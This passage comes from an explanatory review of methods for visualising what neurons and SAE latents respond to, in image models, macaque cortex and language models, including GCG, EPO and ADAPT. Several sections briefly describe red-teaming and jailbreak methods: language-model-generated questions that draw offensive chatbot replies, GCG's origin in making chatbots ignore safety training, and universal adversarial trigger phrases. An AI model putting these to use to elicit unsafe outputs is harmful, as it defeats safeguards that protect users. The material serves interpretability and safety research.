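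The generator produced worse images for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worse still for ResNet50. It had learned to invert CaffeNet in particular, but the greater depth of the other networks may also have weakened the gradients.

The same kind of generator later worked on living neurons, where no gradient is available. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, showed macaques 40 generated images at a time while recording from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They kept the ten codes whose images produced the most firing and made 30 new ones by mutating and recombining codes from the previous round, for up to 250 rounds. In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, firing in response to the generated images changed significantly over the session, almost always upwards. The best generated image and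 the best natural image produced significantly different responses in 25 experiments, and the response to the generated image was stronger in 24 of them. The neurons also tended to respond more strongly to new photographs that more closely resembled the final generated image, as measured by the activations of an artificial network. This is good evidence that the images reflected what the neurons respond to, even though many of them showed no identifiable object.

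### Optimising a prompt for a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, produce much more realistic pictures than the 2016 generator. Many of them follow a text prompt, and two recent methods optimise this prompt. DiffExplainer, which Pennisi and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts a soft prompt, a list of numbers that takes the place of words. The pictures can be realistic, but nobody can read the prompt. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, therefore search for actual words. Their method works as follows:

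1. Start with a sentence that has one or more blanks, such as "a picture of a ___", and put a soft prompt in front of it.
2. Have BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, choose a word for each blank. The soft prompt influences its choice.
3. Give the completed sentence to Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, which generates a picture.
4. Run the picture through the classifier and measure the activation of the target unit.
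5. Work out how the soft prompt should change to raise the activation, change it slightly, and repeat.

Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, so the method uses a mathematical device called the Gumbel-softmax, which picks one word but still supplies a usable gradient. BERT, Stable Diffusion and the classifier all stay fixed. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \ell(n_k) - \sum_i \log s_{i,y_i}$$

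*n<sub>k</sub>* is the activation of target unit *k*. The function ℓ(*n*) is −*n* for an internal neuron and −log *n* for a class output, where *n* is a probability. Carnemolla and colleagues added the second sum because the gradient was too weak after passing back through the whole chain. For each blank *i*, the method stores the word *y<sub>i</sub>* that has activated the target most on average, and *s* is the probability that BERT gives to that word. The second sum therefore makes BERT more likely to choose that word again.

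For internal units, the researchers used a robust version of ResNet50 and took the five most important neurons in its second-to-last layer for each of 30 classes. People had already labelled these neurons "core", meaning relevant to the object, or "spurious". All five neurons for "dog sled" were spurious, and none responded to a sled. The researchers optimised a single word for each neuron, then asked 100 people how the resulting picture resembled the part of a real photograph that activated the neuron. People more often saw a similarity in meaning or context with DEXTER and in shape, colour or texture with DiffExplainer, and they chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032).

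That pattern makes sense, because words describe snow well but describe a particular curve or texture poorly. DEXTER may therefore be a bad match for units that detect things without a name, however good the picture generator becomes.

The researchers also compared image quality using CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match text. The quality score depends on whether a picture is closer to "Good photo" or "Bad photo". It averaged 0.94 for DEXTER, 0.89 for DiffExplainer and 0.74 for the 2016 method. But Stable Diffusion can make a good photo of almost anything, so a high score is only weak evidence that the picture shows what the unit responds to.

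**For output classes**, they generated 100 images from each final prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target class. The averages over 30 classes were as follows:

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43% | 86% | 65% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% | 60% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33% | 48% | 40% |
| DEXTER, several words | 63% | 88% | 75% |

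Almost all of DEXTER's advantage over naming the class came from the spurious classes, where the classifier relies on something other than the object. The comparison puts DiffExplainer at a disadvantage, because putting its result into words loses whatever words cannot express. Removing the second sum from the loss lowered DEXTER's average from 75% to 12%.

A more informative test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds near water. A classifier trained on it can therefore do well by relying on the background. For the landbird class, DEXTER found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for the waterbird class it found "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". These words all name backgrounds rather than birds, which matches the known flaw in the data.

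### Visualising SAE latents inside a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied the approach to a diffusion model itself. Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation, targets SAE latents in one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that others had fine-tuned on pictures in different artistic styles. The model removes noise from a compressed code for the picture over as many as 1,000 time-steps. A latent may respond to different things at different steps, so the researchers find up to three steps at which it is most often among the 20 most active latents, then visualise it separately at each one.

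To get a reasonable starting point for the search, the researchers generate a picture while adding the latent's direction to the layer's activations, which is known as steering. They then optimise the picture's compressed code for 100 steps, which takes about a minute. Before each step, they mix in fresh noise in the proportion the model would normally receive at that point, though this helped some visualisations and harmed others. The regularisers include random transformations, a filter that favours coarse patterns, and two penalties that keep the code's values within the range the picture decoder can handle.

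One latent produced diagonal strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every time-step tested and from different random starts. Its top dataset examples shared this diagonal composition but no object or texture, and the composition would have been easy to miss in the photographs alone. Another latent produced human figures at two of its three time-steps and plain images at the third. Others produced roses, cables and waterfall foam. These are selected cases that the researchers judged by eye, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

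Individual channels in the same layer gave much less readable images. The image for one channel mixed the eyes, noses, paws and feathers of various animals, and that channel's dataset examples included dogs, cats and bears. The researchers attribute the difference in readability to the SAE, which is plausible, but they also used different penalties for channels and latents, and steered the latents ten times as strongly. Activation did not distinguish the readable images from the unreadable ones. The mixed-animal channel reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use, and the diagonal latent reached 10.6, compared with 3 to 4.

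### Whether the meaning comes from the unit or the generator

Any generator may add features that the unit does not respond to, and the risk is greater with Stable Diffusion because it can turn one word into a complete scene.

As a direct control in the 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They made the altered classes by cutting each photograph into quarters and rearranging them for one network, swapping the colour channels for another, and blurring the pictures for the third. They then visualised the class outputs with the same generator as before. The images showed normal objects for the ordinary classes and cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurred objects for the altered ones. The generator could therefore produce kinds of images that were absent from its training data.

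The researchers also investigated why the images generated for some classes, such as "school bus", showed patches of texture instead of whole objects. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the whole bus in a standard pose. When the researchers moved these photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, the images generated for that class showed whole buses with wheels and windows. Both experiments suggest that the generated images reflect what the network learned. But they concern class outputs, whose images can be compared with the training data, and there is no such standard for an unlabelled hidden neuron.

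In another case, described in the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, researchers used a generator to search for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches but no birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed that the search had exposed a real fault.

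The controls for DEXTER are weaker. Carnemolla and colleagues started some searches from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the final prompts worked as well as before (77% against 75%). This shows that the search can recover from a bad start, but not which parts of the final picture matter to the classifier, because Stable Diffusion also draws whatever usually accompanies the chosen word.

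A second check has the same problem. Adding visual details from DEXTER's written reports about each class to a plain prompt raised the share of images assigned to the right class from 65% to 81%. The largest gain was for "miniskirt", which went from 19% to 100%. But the added detail was "women wearing miniskirts", which may have just made Stable Diffusion draw the skirt more clearly. Editing a photograph, as with the bird, would have been a better test.

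In latent visualisation by optimisation, the steered starting picture is the most likely source of meaning that doesn't come from the unit itself. Without it, every latent and channel in the calibration tests gave noise. Yet steering produced only vague grey-beige strokes for the diagonal latent and mostly plain grey-blue images for the human-figure latent, so the clear content must have appeared during the optimisation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also found that a house-like shape that appeared while they were steering one channel was a false lead, because the same random start produced the same shape for unrelated channels. Running several units from the same start is an easy control that any of these methods could adopt.

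The most direct evidence about internal units comes from using two generators on the same target. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared DeePSim, the type of generator used in the 2016 work, with BigGAN, which was used in the 2022 attack. BigGAN's images looked far more like photographs of objects, but DeePSim was much better at reproducing random photographs. BigGAN tended to produce objects whatever the photograph showed.

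In 154 sessions with two monkeys, researchers optimised images for the same recording site through two generators at once, DeePSim and BigGAN. For one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the two images triggered about the same amount of firing. Both images contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the BigGAN image. Anyone who had seen only that image would probably have concluded that the site responds to birds.

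Across all sessions, pairs of images from the same site were only slightly more alike than pairs from different sites. Their average similarities were 0.414 and 0.397, about a fifth of a standard deviation apart. This measure compares whole images and could miss a small shared part, but the result suggests that the generator determines most of what a viewer sees. In the primary visual cortex, where many cells respond to simple patterns such as edges, BigGAN, the realistic generator, did not raise the firing rate in any of the ten sessions, while DeePSim raised it in all of them.

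The researchers ran the same comparison on units in artificial networks. Images from the same unit were again more alike than images from different units, and DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer they tested, including the class outputs. A more realistic generator is therefore not necessarily better for this purpose. It would be safer to use two very different generators, base the description of a unit on what their images share, and test that description on natural photographs.

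## Demonstrations on text: searching for the words a neuron responds to

The image methods all change the input in small steps along a gradient, which is impossible with discrete tokens. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that the word "green" cannot change gradually into the word "red" the way a green pixel can turn red.

A language model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers, and does all later calculations with these lists. Because these numbers are continuous, one could optimise the embeddings as if they were pixels and then replace each one with the nearest real token. But the search usually ends far from the embeddings of all real tokens, which are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

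Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how far optimised inputs are from real words. For 924 neurons in BERT, they optimised an input one token long, with no penalty to keep it natural. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the real word that activated each neuron most. The average cosine similarity between an optimised input and the nearest word was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

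Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words are poor descriptions of single neurons, since even the best word reaches only about 3% of the possible activation. They also note that the optimised inputs may be adversarial, like the noise that fools image classifiers. This seems likely to explain much of the gap. BERT never receives such embeddings in normal use, so an activation of 42.5 is weak evidence of how the neuron responds to text. The experiment also used only single words, so a neuron that detects a phrase would appear to respond only weakly.

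The same search worked better on groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the researchers selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised an input to activate the whole group. With groups of 250 neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was the original word 67% of the time. They admit that this may seem circular, because they used the word to choose the neurons, but the result shows that the search can recover a word when the target contains enough information about it.

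### The two text methods cited in 2022

Casper and colleagues cited two papers when they suggested a text version of their attack. Both papers describe attacks on a model's outputs, but either method could target a neuron instead.

The method of Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, is the closest to the image attack because it searches generator codes. They looked for a short phrase that would make a classifier misclassify many different texts when placed before them. Their generator turns a code, which is a list of random numbers, into a phrase. The method computes how to change these numbers to increase the classifier's loss, changes them, and pulls them back if they have moved too far from the starting point, since unusual codes give poor text. To get a gradient through the generator's choice of words, they used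 a technique similar to the Gumbel-softmax in DEXTER. They ran the search from 256 starting points and chose the phrase with the best combination of low classifier accuracy and low cross-entropy under the language model GPT-2.

The phrase "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews from 83% to 9%. An earlier method that searches for words without a generator cut it to 3%, but people who compared phrases from the two methods chose the generator's as more natural 78% of the time. They still judged only 44% of the generator's phrases natural, compared with 83% of real text.

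Song and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment, so that the phrase could not turn a negative review into a positive one. It is less clear why the phrase works. Perhaps "deeply affected" resembles praise for a moving film, but testing this would require trying other phrases that resemble such praise, just as the traffic light was used to test the explanation based on coloured circles.

To apply this method to a neuron, one would replace the classifier's loss with the neuron's activation. The search would still average over many texts, so it would favour a phrase that activates the neuron whatever text follows it. Such a phrase would be the closest text equivalent of a patch that works in many photographs.

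Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, avoid the problem that text is discrete by having one language model write questions for another. A classifier scores the second model's replies for offensiveness. In the simplest version, the first model continued the line "List of questions to ask someone: 1." Of the 500,000 questions it produced, 3.7% drew offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Including successful questions in the prompt as examples raised this rate, as did training the first model on them.

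The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the question-writer when a reply was offensive. To keep the questions varied, they penalised it for departing from the original language model. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of all the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

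This method needs only a score for each text, not gradients, and a neuron's activation could be that score. The texts would be fluent from the start because a language model wrote them. But if a neuron responds only to something rare, the first 500,000 texts might all fail to activate it, leaving the later stages with nothing to build on. Reinforcement learning could also converge on one thing that activates a polysemantic neuron and miss the rest, as it converged on "invisible".

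### Blending words with Gumbel-softmax

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) had optimised text for units inside a network four years before the proposal, in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. They represent a text as a table *X*, with one row for each position and one column for each word in the vocabulary. Each row is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the column of the chosen word and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying *X* by the table of all embeddings gives the embeddings of the text.

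If the entries of *X* can be fractions, each position can hold a blend of words, and the search can change the blend gradually. A function called the softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The best blend may still be an even mixture of many words, unlike anything the network met in training. Poerner and colleagues therefore used the Gumbel-softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left[\frac{\log q + g}{\tau}\right]$$

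Here *q* is the list of weights at one position, *g* is random noise from a particular distribution, and τ is the temperature. A high temperature spreads the weight over many words, and a low one puts almost all of it on a single word. The search starts at a high temperature and slowly lowers it, so that it tries blends of words first and ends with individual words.

The test network was Imaginet, a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One half predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. The optimised five-word texts activated their target neurons more strongly than the best five-word sequences from the captions did. Versions of the method without Gumbel noise did worse than searching the captions.

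For one unit in the visual half, the sequence from the captions with the highest activation was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.4. The optimised text, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.5 (the misspelling comes from the network's vocabulary). Optimised texts for the visual half rarely contained words like "a" and "and", which suggests that this half does not respond to them. That would be hard to learn from the captions, because such words are so common in them.

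Another unit gives the score for "race" as the next word. The caption sequence that activated it most was about horse racing, but its optimised text also mentioned motorbikes, so optimisation revealed something that the top dataset example did not show. The single units in these examples all belong to Imaginet's output layers. In the hidden layers, Poerner and colleagues optimised groups of neurons, because a single neuron there reaches its upper limit too easily to make a useful test.

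Bäuerle and Wexler tried the same approach on individual neurons in BERT, a much larger network, and it mostly failed. They started each search from one of the neuron's ten most activating sentences in a large corpus. The search could change any word, so it should at least have matched its starting point. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, although the sentence quickly became gibberish. Other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. Limiting the search to a single word helped, but not reliably.

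They identified two likely causes. In one search, "hands" would have activated the neuron more than any other word in that position, but it had little weight in the blend. As the temperature fell, "hands" dropped out, leaving a choice of three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. In another search, the neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings, so the activation was little help in steering the search towards "for".

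Bäuerle and Wexler had more success when they targeted a whole layer. They recorded a layer's activations for a sentence, then started from a random sentence and searched for a text that would reproduce them. The search recovered many of the original words, especially from early layers, and some of the errors were close in meaning, such as "venues" for "sites", so the technique can find words in BERT. Targeting a whole layer probably worked better because a layer contains far more information about each word than a single neuron does, which would also fit Baeumel and colleagues' results with groups.

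### Estimating the effect of swapping a token

A different approach is to stay with real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to guess which swaps are worth trying. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced this estimate in *HotFlip*, a method for attacking text classifiers. Applied to the activation *f* of a unit, it says that

$$f(\text{new text}) - f(\text{old text}) \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla f$$

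where *e*<sub>old</sub> and *e*<sub>new</sub> are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement, and ∇*f* is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at that position.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The current token's embedding is (1, 0), the gradient there is (0.5, 2), and a candidate's embedding is (0, 1). Swapping in the candidate would change the embedding by (−1, 1), so the predicted gain is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 1.5.

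This prediction assumes that the gradient stays the same from one embedding to the other. That is reasonable for a tiny step, but a swap is a large one. The real gain could be 0.2, or the activation could fall. The only way to find out is to make the swap and run the model on the new text (a forward pass).

The estimate is inaccurate, but it saves a lot of computation. A prompt of 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 600,000 single swaps, far too many to test one by one. Estimating the effects of all of them takes only one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" made a classifier label a news story "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence, instead of "World" with 57%.

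Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the estimate to shortlist the tokens with the highest predicted gains, then ran the model with each one and kept the best. They wanted to find prompts that bring out what a model has learned, rather than to attack it. Their best prompt for getting RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to classify film reviews added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each review. With this prompt, RoBERTa's accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. Such text can evidently be very effective without meaning anything to a person, which is a problem for anyone hoping to infer a neuron's function from it.

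GCG turns the same idea into a general search. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, describe its steps:

1. Start with a random prompt.
2. Compute the gradients and shortlist the *k* most promising replacement tokens.
3. Choose a random position and make a batch of candidate prompts, each with a token from the shortlist in that position.
4. Run the model on every candidate, keep the best one, and return to step 2.

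Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 to find prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety training. The search works for any objective with a gradient, including a neuron's activation, but it does not favour readable text.

### EPO: adding fluency to the search

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, adapted GCG to visualise the inside of a language model. Their method, EPO, uses a fluency penalty as its prior and not a text generator. For a prompt *t* of *n* tokens, the objective is

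$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, H(t)$$

where *H(t)* is the cross-entropy of the prompt. A language model computes it by predicting each token from the ones before it, and it is high when the actual tokens come as a surprise. Excerpts of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat values below about 6 as reasonably normal.

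The weight λ determines how much activation the search gives up for fluency. Two of the paper's prompts for the same neuron illustrate this. One is mostly gibberish, ending in "KKril%). example,", and has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The other, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The gibberish scores higher at λ = 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), but the fluent prompt scores higher at λ = 1 (3.86 to 2.00). The gibberish has 2.82 more activation and 4.68 more cross-entropy, so the fluent prompt scores higher once λ exceeds 2.82 / 4.68, or about 0.6.

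There is no single correct value of λ. If this neuron's activations were all ten times smaller, the switch would come at 0.06. EPO therefore searches with several values at once. In the experiments, it worked as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency penalty, and shortlist 512 replacement tokens for each position.
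3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and swap one randomly chosen token in each copy for one from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 new prompts to measure their activation and cross-entropy.
5. For each value of λ, keep the new prompt with the highest score. One prompt can win for several values.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keep only the best prompt for that value, and continue from there.

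The last step includes restarts because the search often gets stuck at a prompt that no single swap can improve. Discarding seven of the eight prompts makes the results worse at first, but within ten rounds they are usually better than before at every level of fluency. When Thompson and colleagues required a different winner for each λ, the search did substantially worse.

The search produces a set of prompts called a Pareto frontier. For each prompt in the set, it found no other that was both more fluent and more activating. The user can then decide how much fluency to give up for higher activation. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0.

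The model that measures fluency can differ from the one under study, as long as both divide text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models gave more understandable prompts. In the published experiments, they used Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, for both purposes.

### Results on Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues first tried EPO on outputs, searching for prompts that would make Pythia predict a chosen word. They rejected any prompt that contained the word, because the search otherwise tended to repeat it. The image attack's penalty on patches that resemble the target class has much the same purpose.

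For the target "dog", one result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", after which "dog" was the most likely next token. It was no longer the most likely when "a" replaced "your". When the search allowed a higher cross-entropy, it found "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", which favoured "dog" more strongly.

They then ran EPO once on each of six inner neurons, without selecting neurons that looked interpretable. For a neuron in layer 27, "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." gave an activation of −0.11. Replacing the final full stop with "m" raised it to 2.27. The comparison is useful evidence because only one token changed, but it doesn't show which other endings would work.

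For a neuron in layer 12, all seven prompts on the frontier contained "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and ended in "un", as if the next word would be "unscathed". The seven prompts came from one run and are largely edited versions of one another, so they are not independent findings. A different random start might have led to a different phrase.

#### The "example" neuron

To see how much the starting point matters, Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 (L10.N5). The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. A single run could therefore have missed what activates this neuron most.

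Prompts that activated the neuron above 5 almost always contained a phrase that introduces an example, such as "for example", "eg", "so if" or the Spanish "ejemplo". Some of these phrases were misspelled, such as "exmaple" and "Exsample". Below 5, the neuron responded to many other things, so "example neuron" describes only its strongest responses.

The search also produced unusual combinations, such as "i.e. for example" and "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues report that these activate the neuron more strongly than "i.e." or "for example" alone. They suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. A search of natural text would be unlikely to prompt this hypothesis, because people rarely write both phrases together.

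The published prompts give this hypothesis only limited support. One ending in "(ie example, if" has an activation of 6.71, lower than the 7.34 for the fluent prompt ending in "so for example". The two prompts with the highest activations, 10.16 and 10.13, end in "example," and "so for example", neither of which is an unusual combination. The text before these phrases must matter a good deal, since "so for example" gives 7.34 after one text and 10.13 after another.

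Three of the 14 published prompts mention percentages, and others mention a price, a phone number or a column of a table. The neuron might respond most strongly to examples of a value that somebody has to fill in. Fourteen selected prompts are too few to tell, but one could easily test this by inserting "i.e.", "for example" and "i.e. for example" into the same set of ordinary sentences, some about values and some not, and comparing the activations. Searching for one phrase that works in many texts, as Song and colleagues did, would also help separate the phrase's effect from that of its context.

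Thompson and colleagues compared their EPO prompts with the 64 excerpts that activated the neuron most among 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, close to that of normal text, the EPO prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher. At higher cross-entropies, their activations were well above any in the data. However, EPO had 60 attempts to beat the dataset search.

#### A neuron that nobody could interpret

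Thompson and colleagues write that the behaviour of neuron 1000 in layer 3 is "not easily decipherable". EPO found prompts that activated it more strongly than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6. In these prompts, the neuron's activation depended mostly on the last few tokens, but it was unclear what those tokens had in common. Some prompts contained words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem", others contained list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending" also had a strong effect. Unlike L10.N5, this neuron had no activation level above which a single theme dominated.

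To find out which tokens in their prompts mattered, they also tested 32 replacement tokens at each position and recorded the largest and smallest drops in activation. The exact token is important if even the best replacement causes a large drop, but if only some replacements do, several tokens can play the same role. In their examples, a neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones. This check is useful because it changes one token at a time, though it applies only to the prompts that the search happened to find.

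#### Random directions and the cost of a search

A broader test used random directions in the residual stream, the running list of 5,120 numbers that each layer of Pythia reads and adds to. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 directions in each of seven layers and searched for text that pushed the stream as far as possible along each one. They compared EPO with 1,024 random prompts and with the best match from 100 million tokens of the Pile.

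EPO produced the strongest activations when there was no limit on cross-entropy. When the researchers counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the two methods gave broadly similar results, but the dataset search did slightly better. This comparison slightly favours the dataset search, because the researchers did not apply the limit to its excerpts, and some real text has a cross-entropy above 6.

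A random direction may have no meaning, so the test measures how well the search finds high activations, not whether people can interpret the results. The test suggests that, for fairly natural text, EPO reaches activations little higher than those found by searching a large dataset. EPO's main advantage is that it can go beyond natural text, where it may find an informative combination like "i.e. for example" or gibberish.

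With these settings, one EPO run takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor, mostly because the model has to process every candidate. The 60 runs on L10.N5 would take over three hours, and a single run on each of 1,000 neurons would take more than two days. Searching a dataset also takes a lot of computation, but one pass through the text can record the top examples for thousands of neurons at once. EPO is better suited to studying a few units closely.

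Thompson and colleagues expected that better searches would need fewer runs. Swapping single tokens is a weakness because many words consist of two. Changing only half of such a word usually produces nonsense, so the search may reject the change even if replacing the whole word would improve both activation and fluency. Later variants of EPO can insert and delete tokens, or have another language model rewrite the prompts, as in *ContextBench* (2025).

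## Comparisons of text search methods on the same units

Thompson and colleagues tried EPO on only a few neurons. Two later papers compared several search methods on much larger sets of SAE latents, and their results for EPO conflict. In *ContextBench*, EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on 92% of the latents compared. Cardoso and colleagues, who developed a rival method called ADAPT, found GCG ahead of EPO on 63% of theirs. The results differ mostly because the methods were run and scored differently.

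### Why the search gets stuck, and three remedies

GCG and EPO both use gradients to shortlist tokens, then test the shortlisted swaps. Cardoso and colleagues checked how good the shortlist is, using 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They took prompts from earlier GCG runs and tried swapping in tokens from two sources: the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, and the model's own predictions of which token was likely at that position.

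The swaps that raised the activation came almost evenly from all parts of the shortlist ranked by gradient, so the gradient was not a good guide to which swaps would help. It was still somewhat informative, because the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. Many useful tokens suggested by the model's predictions had poor gradients, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting.

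The starting prompt also affects the result. On another 50 latents, weighted towards difficult ones, the researchers ran GCG three times from text written by a language model and three times from random tokens. Starting from the written text gave a higher activation in 62% of comparisons. Results also varied between runs from the same start. The median gap between the best and worst runs was 0.20 times the highest activation in the dataset.

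The two papers propose three remedies, which all let the search make larger or more varied changes to a prompt. EPO-Assist, from *ContextBench*, pauses EPO every 50 rounds and gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o writes new prompts, including some grammatical paraphrases of the best ones, and EPO continues by editing these. GPT-4o gets no description of the latent, so it has to infer the pattern from EPO's prompts.

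EPO-Inpainting, from the same paper, does the following every 15 rounds:

1. Measure the latent's activation at each token of the prompt.
2. Keep the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations.
3. Keep each of the other tokens with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the sentence's structure.
4. Have LLaDA, a language model that can use the text on both sides of a gap, fill in everything else.
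5. Return the new prompt to EPO.

ADAPT changes the start of the search as well as the edits:

1. Begin with a large number of single tokens, divided into three groups. Repeatedly add likely tokens and keep the sequences with the highest activations, a procedure known as beam search.
2. Choose ten of the resulting prompts and edit them for 25 rounds. Each round uses either gradient-based swaps or swaps from the model's predictions, with equal probability.
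3. After each round, keep the two best prompts in every group. Give the remaining places to the new prompts that improved most on their group's previous best.
4. Gradually introduce a fluency penalty, so that it has little effect early on.

The groups stop one promising phrase from dominating the search. During the first step, ADAPT also inserts tokens in the middle of a prompt, because it measures the activation at the last token only. If it could only add tokens at the end, it would produce "foo foo foo" for a latent that responds to the word "foo", when a better context before a single "foo" might give a higher activation.

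### What each comparison found

*ContextBench* contains 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose them by how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or to whole passages. Each property has three levels, and each of the 27 combinations includes at least two latents. The latents range from one that detects semicolons to one that responds to German text. The published results cover only the 102 latents from Gemma.

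Besides the gradient-based methods, the researchers tested GPT-4o on its own. They gave GPT-4o each latent's top dataset examples and its automatically written description from the website Neuronpedia. The table gives the share of latents on which each search method reached a higher activation than the alternative, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which the researchers consider typical of human writing.

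| Method | Beat GCG | Beat GPT-4o | Beat top dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 92.4% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 93.7% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 92.4% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GCG | – | 82.1% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o produced text within the permitted range for only 75 latents, so its results cover fewer cases than the others. EPO-Inpainting and EPO-Assist improved modestly on EPO, beating it on 60% and 57% of latents respectively. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist runs from 47% to 66%, so its advantage may be due to chance.

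On average, EPO's outputs produced about three times the highest activation found in the training text. This average may be unreliable, because one dataset example has a ratio of 35, although by definition none should exceed 1. The win percentages are more reliable, since dividing two activations by the same number does not change which is higher.

For two of the latents, the EPO methods found something that the existing evidence had missed. The top dataset examples for one suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with texts that mentioned famous people from the past. The other responds mostly to the number "1", which the EPO methods found. GPT-4o followed a misleading description on Neuronpedia and wrote texts that activated this latent only weakly. This is a good argument for optimisation, though GPT-4o might have done much better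 if it could have tested and revised its texts.

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen for similar properties. BEAST builds a prompt by beam search without using gradients. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%. GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, and the two often failed on different latents. This probably explains much of ADAPT's success, since it combines beam search with gradients.

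They also searched for prompts that activate two latents at once. Simply adding the activations would let the search concentrate on the easier latent, so they used a score that rewards balance:

$$\left(f_1^{0.1} + f_2^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

Activations of 10 and 0 give a pair of latents a score of 10, while activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120. For one latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", which refers to the Marvel character Tony Stark. Not every pair can be activated together, because the two latents may need different tokens in the same place. Optimisation still has a clear advantage over searching a dataset for this task, because a dataset may contain few texts that activate both latents.

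### Why the two papers rank EPO and GCG differently

The limit on cross-entropy in *ContextBench* may well explain the different results. GCG does not optimise for fluency, and only 124 of its 306 outputs fell within this limit, compared with 754 of 838 for EPO. Cardoso and colleagues set no such limit and compared raw activations.

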